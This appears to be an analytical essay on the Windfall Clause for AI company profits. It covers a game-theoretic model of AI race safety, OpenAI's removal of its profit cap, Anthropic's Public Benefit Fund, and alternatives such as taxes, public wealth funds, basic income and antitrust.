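Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the pledge could concentrate power. The head of an ordinary company has fairly little money to spend without oversight, because most of the profit belongs to shareholders, including anyone whose index fund holds the stock. A promise to spend money "for the benefit of humanity" is so vague that, in practice, managers would probably decide what it meant. They couldn't spend the money on personal luxuries, but very rich people often have political interests, and for pursuing those interests a vast philanthropic account is roughly as good as personal wealth.

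Ben West, a commenter on the post, illustrated this with numbers, and Larks agreed with his summary. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that could pledge to give away half its profits. Without the pledge, the founder can spend 10% of the profits on anything. With it, the founder gets 5% to spend on anything and directs another 50% to good causes. A founder who cares a lot about those causes may prefer the pledge.

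The illustrative function would take far less than half of a company's profits at any likely level of profit. Even so, if profits were 2% of GWP, the founder would keep about 9% of them and direct another 10.5%, nearly doubling the founder's total influence over the money.

If so, the pledge would raise the prize for winning a race to build advanced AI and make losing worse. The heads of rival companies probably own shares in the winner, directly or through funds, and those shares would pay less. These rivals would also have to watch somebody whose politics they may detest spend trillions of dollars. Larks expects them to race harder to prevent this, and regards the faster race as a more serious problem than inequality.

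Another commenter pointed out that the report's three sketches all give the money to a body outside the company's control, and argued that it is therefore wrong to say the chief executive would spend it. Larks answered that he was criticising the pledge as companies seemed likely to carry it out. He knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose, and thought that managers would have great discretion over the design of one. He thought a board might stop the worst abuses but would probably let managers choose among causes.

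American law gives this worry some support. After reviewing cases such as the settlement over Armand Hammer's museum, O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that courts don't appear to object when managers give company money to their "pet charities". The courts' deference to directors, which allows them to sign the pledge, could also allow them to pick a friendly distributor.

Larks proposes that companies name the beneficiaries in advance, and all name the same ones, so that nobody needs to win the race to control the donations. His candidates include the American government, the United Nations, investors in every AI company and all people equally. He thinks none is ideal, and that paying the investors would probably break competition law. Equal payments to everyone come close to the Windfall Trust, except that he insists on cash, because trustees who spend money on people's behalf have to decide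 what is good for them. Paying everyone equally in cash looks like the best answer to his objection. It gives up some effectiveness but leaves much less for managers or their rivals to fight over.

### A model of the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study whether a pledge would make a race safer. The model builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies compete to be first to develop AI that transforms society. Each company has a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chooses 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

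Each company values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. **Enmity** measures how much less a company values a rival's safe victory than its own. At an enmity of 0, it values both equally. At 0.5, it values the rival's victory half as much as its own, and at 1, it considers the rival's victory no better than disaster.

When companies know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability Δ and the enmity *e*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

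(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

A pledge commits the winner to donate a fixed share of the prize. **Donation enmity** measures how bad it is for a company, compared with disaster, if the prize goes to the pledge's causes. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a company values donated profits at 60% of profits it keeps. In the model, winners and losers value the donated part equally, so a pledge narrows the difference in value between winning and losing. The runner-up then has less to gain by cutting corners on safety, and the leader can be more careful.

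Bova and colleagues' main example has two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a pledge, the risk of disaster is 22.9%, averaged over all possible capabilities. Each company is equally likely to win, so a race that ends safely is worth 0.75 to it on average, halfway between 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing. Multiplying this by the 77.1% chance of safety gives an expected payoff of 0.578.

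If the companies pledge the whole prize, they have nothing left to race for and the risk falls to zero. Each then receives 1 minus its donation enmity, which is more than 0.578 if donation enmity is below about 0.42. A company could therefore dislike the donations quite strongly and still gain by signing.

Under the Windfall Clause, companies would pledge much less than the whole prize, so the next table applies the model's formulas to smaller pledges, with a donation enmity of 0.4.

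| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 21.6% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 75% | 8.7% | 0.582 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

A company with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe about a tenth of them under the illustrative function. A pledge of that size barely reduces the risk of disaster and leaves both companies slightly worse off than if they had not signed. They benefit only if they pledge more than about 64% of the prize, but the illustrative function never requires more than half of a company's profits. If donation enmity were below about 0.38, a 10% pledge would leave both companies better off, but the risk of disaster would still exceed 20%.

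Even these figures may overstate the pledge's effect. In the model, the prize can include market share and economic power. The winner would keep both under the Windfall Clause, so giving away a tenth of the profits could mean giving up much less than a tenth of the prize.

The case for a full pledge gets stronger as the race becomes more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the risk without a pledge is about 45%, and companies would gain from pledging everything at any donation enmity below about 0.67. They would sign even if they preferred a rival to keep the money rather than give it to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues sensibly warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to encourage signatures.

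The pledge's effect on the race also depends on who controls the donations. Suppose Larks is right that the winning company's boss would direct them. The boss may value the donated money as much as profits, and the losers may dislike the donations as much as they would dislike the rival keeping the money. The gap between winning and losing would then stay the same, and the pledge would not slow the race. If the losers feared the rival's political spending more than its profits, the pledge would make the race more dangerous. The pledge can therefore make the race safer only if every company can tolerate whoever distributes the money.

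### Would the leader keep the promise?

A company might regret signing once it learned that it was ahead. Bova and colleagues examine this by modelling a "late" pledge, which companies agree on when they already know each other's capabilities. They find that a late pledge is often easier to agree on than an early one, because the companies can set it just high enough to make the leader fully safe. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.4. A pledge of about 53% would raise the leader's safety from 0.6 to 1 and its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.79, and the runner-up would gain too.

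Their formulas do not support their inference that companies would have no reason to abandon an early pledge in the middle of a race. Suppose that the two companies in the main example have pledged the whole prize, again with a donation enmity of 0.4. If the pledge stands, the leader's payoff is 0.6. If it lapses, the payoff equals the level of safety the leader would choose without a pledge, which is above 0.6 whenever the leader is ahead by more than 0.3. In the model, every capability between 0 and 2 is equally likely, so the leader would gain from abandoning the pledge in about 72% of races. In 56% of races, the leader would be fully safe without a pledge, so any pledge would only cost it money.

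The late-pledge result shows that companies in a close race could often reach a new bargain. But a leader that was well ahead would want to escape the old bargain, so a court would need to enforce the pledge.

The model assumes that companies keep their promises, that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, that there is a single winner, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. It also assumes that a disaster destroys all the value of the technology for every company equally, which gives companies a strong selfish reason to care about safety. If most of the harm fell on outsiders, companies would have less to lose by neglecting safety.

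### Innovation and investment

A pledge could also discourage useful work. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are too unlikely to make up much of a company's expected value, so giving some away should hardly affect its decisions today. In a footnote, they cite contrary evidence that a few enormous successes produce much of the return on venture capital. Investors who back an AI company hoping for such a success may care a great deal about what happens to the largest profits.

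The incentive also changes once a company is in the 20% bracket. Suppose it needs a 10% return to justify an investment, and a project would return 15% before tax. Corporate tax at 21% reduces the return to 11.9%, which is still enough. If the pledge takes another 20% of the pre-tax return and the company cannot deduct the payment, the return falls to 8.9% and the company should drop the project. The decision depends on whether the remaining return covers the cost of capital, so the report's point that the company keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax does not help much here.

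O'Keefe and colleagues add that less innovation might be acceptable, because some AI development puts the public at risk and because sharing a windfall may matter more than enlarging it. The argument about risk has some merit, but the pledge is a crude way to act on it because it takes the same share of profits from a safe medical breakthrough as from a reckless product.

Investors could also move their money to companies that have not signed, which can offer higher returns. Signing might then cause the more responsible companies to lose the race. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, and they would address it with the share-based version of the pledge, which puts new investors ahead of the distributor. But the distributor or the existing shareholders would then receive less, and a company that raised money often enough could leave the distributor with very little. O'Keefe and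 colleagues acknowledge that the pledge may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

Bova and colleagues use a rule under which no company is bound until every competitor has signed. This rule would solve the problem more directly, because investors would have no unbound competitor to move to. But any serious competitor, including a foreign one, could then block the pledge by refusing to sign.

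## What companies and governments have done instead

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause in the almost seven years since O'Keefe and colleagues set it out in full. In September 2026, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point safety plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have come closest to a promise about profits, through arrangements they designed for themselves.

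### The price of signing has gone up

O'Keefe and colleagues warned that the pledge would become more expensive as success came closer. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year before. At that rate, it would bring in $68 billion a year and owe nothing under the illustrative function even if all of it were profit. But investors expect much larger profits. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

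Nobody can infer the chance of a windfall from a share price, but a rough example shows how much signing might cost. Suppose half of that $1.5 trillion comes from scenarios in which Anthropic earns about 2% of GWP. The clause would take about a tenth of its profits in those scenarios, so signing would cost shareholders around $78 billion, and more if the company could not deduct the payments from its taxable income. In the corrected version of the report's own example, which assumed a 1% chance of a windfall 41 years away, the cost was $1.1 billion. A board could have called that a reasonable charitable gift, but it would have a much harder time justifying $78 billion that way.

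### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI once had a commitment that went further than the Windfall Clause. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it limited what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the company negotiated the multiples with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits by then.

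OpenAI's reasoning was close to Bostrom's. It expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. *An Open Letter*, by the campaign Not For Private Gain, quotes what Altman said in 2020 about the possibility of capturing all future value in the universe: "that is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, and everyone with a stake now owns ordinary shares, which can rise in value without limit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake that Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares if the share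 price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that mark, the more shares the Foundation can acquire, though OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant". The Foundation's stake implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion in 2025, so the warrant would start to pay off at around $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. With ordinary shares, it benefits from any growth without waiting for investors to reach their caps. But if profits became large enough to exhaust all the caps, the nonprofit would have received everything beyond them under the old structure, and now it would receive about a quarter plus whatever the warrant brings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the exchange was terrible, and argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest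 Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to the company's profits.

Treated as a claim on 26% of profits, the stake would still yield more than the Windfall Clause's illustrative function until OpenAI's profits passed about 13% of GWP, or nearly $17 trillion a year in today's world economy. The weakness is who holds the claim. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although a second was due to step back within a year. The Foundation plans to start by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. People anywhere could benefit from new cures, but nobody outside the Foundation has a right to any of the money.

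The end of the cap also shows a danger that gets little attention in the legal analysis of the clause. OpenAI had written the cap into its agreements with investors and staff, but it did not have to break them, because the nonprofit that stood to receive the excess agreed to different terms after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI's reason was that ordinary shares would help it raise capital and hire people. With OpenAI valued at $500 billion, an investor who had bought in when it was worth less than $5 billion would have been past the hundredfold limit on paper, before allowing for dilution. A distributor under the Windfall Clause could come under the same pressure to renegotiate just as its claim became valuable, so its independence from the company matters as much as the wording of the contract.

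### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic, by contrast, promised more as it grew. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later the company filed for its stock market listing. According to *Five Percent, If* (2026), Token Runner's commentary comparing the two documents, the filing describes the shares as already contributed and mentions no vote. The 846.8 million pledged shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.

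Anthropic's board may, but doesn't have to, add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price of $83. The first milestone is therefore about $124.50. A milestone counts only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so a brief spike doesn't qualify.

Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". Its main example is workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It has not said which populations would be paid, or whether they would be American. In a May interview, before the fund existed, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said she hoped that "everyone around the world gets to share in the prosperity" from AI (cited in Pollard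 and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

For now the money has not left the company. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic's board decides on payments until it approves some other arrangement. The shares do not count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the fund holds them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors, while the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. This arrangement offers some protection against managers who want to direct the money towards their own causes, but an outside distributor with a right to sue would offer more.

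The Associated Press article by Pollard and Grantham-Philips reports several criticisms. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to assess. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, saw the announcement mainly as a statement of what Anthropic intends to do later.

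Most of this follows from the choice of an LLC. An American charitable foundation must pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be about $3.7 billion for a fund of this size. An LLC has no such minimum and discloses less. But it can pay individuals in ways that an ordinary charity cannot, which any plan to send people cash would require. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only once the shares reach a public charity. The criticism about control seems the stronger one, because Anthropic could keep the LLC's flexibility and still bind itself to a payment schedule or name an outside body that could enforce it.

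Anthropic says the fund and two older schemes will together give roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. In one scheme, about half its employees have pledged shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. In the other, the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The founders' promises are the largest of the three sums, but they are not binding. Canelakes reports that the company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

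### Five per cent of all profits, or a fifth of the largest

The fund and the clause would pay out under different circumstances. If the 5% stake is treated as a claim on 5% of annual profits, it can be compared with the illustrative function, using the International Monetary Fund's forecast of world output for 2026.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Profits | 5% of profits | Windfall Clause payment |
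|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $63 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% | $126 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
| 0.5% | $631 billion | $32 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $1.26 trillion | $63 billion | $11 billion |
| 1.27% | $1.61 trillion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 2% | $2.53 trillion | $126 billion | $264 billion |
| 5% | $6.31 trillion | $316 billion | $1.02 trillion |

The two are equal when 5% of profits matches the 0.009% of GWP due from the lower bracket plus a fifth of everything above 1%. With profits of *x* per cent of GWP, that is

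0.05*x* = 0.009 + 0.2(*x* − 1), which gives *x* ≈ 1.27

No company has ever earned that much, so in every past case the stake would have paid more than the clause. The stake also has value today, because the shares could be sold. But in the extreme cases the clause was written for, it pays two or three times as much as the stake.

This comparison slightly overstates what the stake is worth. The clause counts profits before tax, whereas shareholders receive money from profits after tax, and only if the company distributes them or the shareholders sell their shares. With a tax rate of 21%, the stake and the clause would yield the same amount when profits reach about 1.2% of GWP.

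The board's power to add shares could matter far more. Suppose investors value Anthropic at 20 times its after-tax earnings. Profits of 1% of GWP would then make it worth about $20 trillion, about 13 times its value at the offer price, and the share price would have passed six milestones. If the board had made the full contribution each time, the fund would own nearly 16% of the company. That stake would give the fund a claim on more of the profits than the clause would collect, until profits exceeded 4% of GWP. The fund could therefore do much of what the clause was meant to do, but only if directors kept choosing to give shares away when each 2% was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

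### Taxes

A government can tax every company in its jurisdiction, including those that would never sign a pledge, and an elected legislature decides how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues say they are "thoroughly supportive of public solutions". Their main reservation is that taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. They also think governments tend to do less good with each dollar than the best charities.

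The clause would spread money much more widely than corporate tax does. If an American company made profits equal to 2% of gross world product, federal corporate tax at 21% would raise about $531 billion, ignoring deductions and foreign taxes. That is around $1,560 for each American and nothing for people elsewhere. The clause would raise $264 billion, or about $32 for each person in the world.

People in poorer countries could also be among those AI hurts most. Many countries have grown richer by manufacturing goods with cheap labour. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that automation erodes this advantage, because machines favour skilled work and global supply chains leave little room to substitute unskilled workers for other inputs. If workers in rich countries lost their jobs first, they would also buy fewer goods from abroad. An American tax on an American AI company would not help a garment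 worker in Bangladesh who had lost their job for these reasons.

A well-designed global tax would fix this, and O'Keefe and colleagues would accept one as a replacement for the clause. That seems right, since such a tax would bind every company and have more legitimacy than a private contract. But the governments that host the richest companies would have to agree to it, and they stand to keep the revenue if they don't. A company can sign the clause without waiting for that agreement.

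Recent tax proposals are national. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper, which it presents in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as a way to start a conversation. According to an unsigned summary, *OpenAI proposes robot taxes wealth fund four day work week*, the paper calls on the American government to rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing corporate income, capital gains and automated labour. The reasoning is that a government that relies on payroll taxes loses revenue just as more people need help. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists safety nets that would start automatically. Like the clause, these have the advantage that people would agree on the response before the crisis.

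### Public wealth funds and the American debate

The same paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns directly to American citizens. AI companies would provide part of the initial money. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The suspicion is understandable, because a company that offers people a dividend may hope they will ask for fewer rules.

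Politicians took up the subject over the summer. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund at the beginning of June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). On 6 July President Trump said that technology companies "making tremendous amounts of money" would make "a contribution to the people of our country". He told his treasury secretary, "You know what I'm talking about", and declined to explain (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). Altman has talked with lawmakers from both parties about sharing equity in AI companies. The idea has support from people who agree on little else, but a fund that owns shares, a tax and a voluntary payment would have very different effects, and Trump's remark could describe any of them.

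O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that a fund could afford meaningful stakes in AI companies or get past their takeover defences. These objections apply to a fund that has to buy shares on the market. They are much weaker if companies donate new shares, as Anthropic did with its own fund, or if a law requires them to.

There is a good case for spreading ownership early instead of waiting to share profits. People who already hold shares do not have to persuade the eventual winner to honour a promise. A fund with a stake in every company does not need to guess which one will win, and its claim does not shrink if several do. If ten companies equally split profits worth 5% of gross world product, a fund with 5% of each would have a claim on $316 billion a year, while the Windfall Clause would yield about $50 billion. If one company earned all of those profits, the clause would yield $1.02 trillion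 and the fund's claim would still be $316 billion.

Early ownership has drawbacks too. Somebody has to give up shares now, even though a windfall may never come, and the shares can lose value quickly. Canelakes notes that an estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, dropped from $156 billion to $144 billion within four days as the share price moved. More importantly, the American proposals would spread ownership only among Americans. A fund could hold shares for everyone in the world, but no government has an obvious reason to set one up.

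### Basic income and antitrust

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a campaign with over 1,000 signers, asks those who benefit from AI to help provide one. People would receive the income without having to prove that they lost their job to AI, which could be very hard to do. But it would still need a tax, a fund or a pledge to pay for it.

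The cost of paying everyone depends heavily on who is included. Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion, while paying everyone in the world that amount would cost $8.3 trillion. A single company would have to earn almost 20% of gross world product for the illustrative function to raise that much. A narrower scheme might also win support more easily. O'Keefe and colleagues cite evidence that people across the political spectrum are more willing to help those who cannot find work through no fault of their own.

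Antitrust law acts earlier, by trying to stop one company from becoming so dominant. It also addresses the company's power directly, while the clause and a tax affect it only by taking money. If competition lowered the price of AI, customers abroad would benefit too, so a national regulator could help people in other countries without intending to.

The difficulty with antitrust enforcement is that AI may naturally favour a few giant companies. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the low cost of serving each extra customer, and the possibility that data and skills from one field will improve a system's performance in another. A regulator that broke up such a company would lose some of those advantages. If skills transfer poorly between fields, they think each industry could instead have its own monopoly, which would give regulators many smaller cases to pursue. Either way, cheaper AI would do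 little for people who lose their jobs to it. Successful antitrust enforcement would also reduce the money collected under the Windfall Clause.
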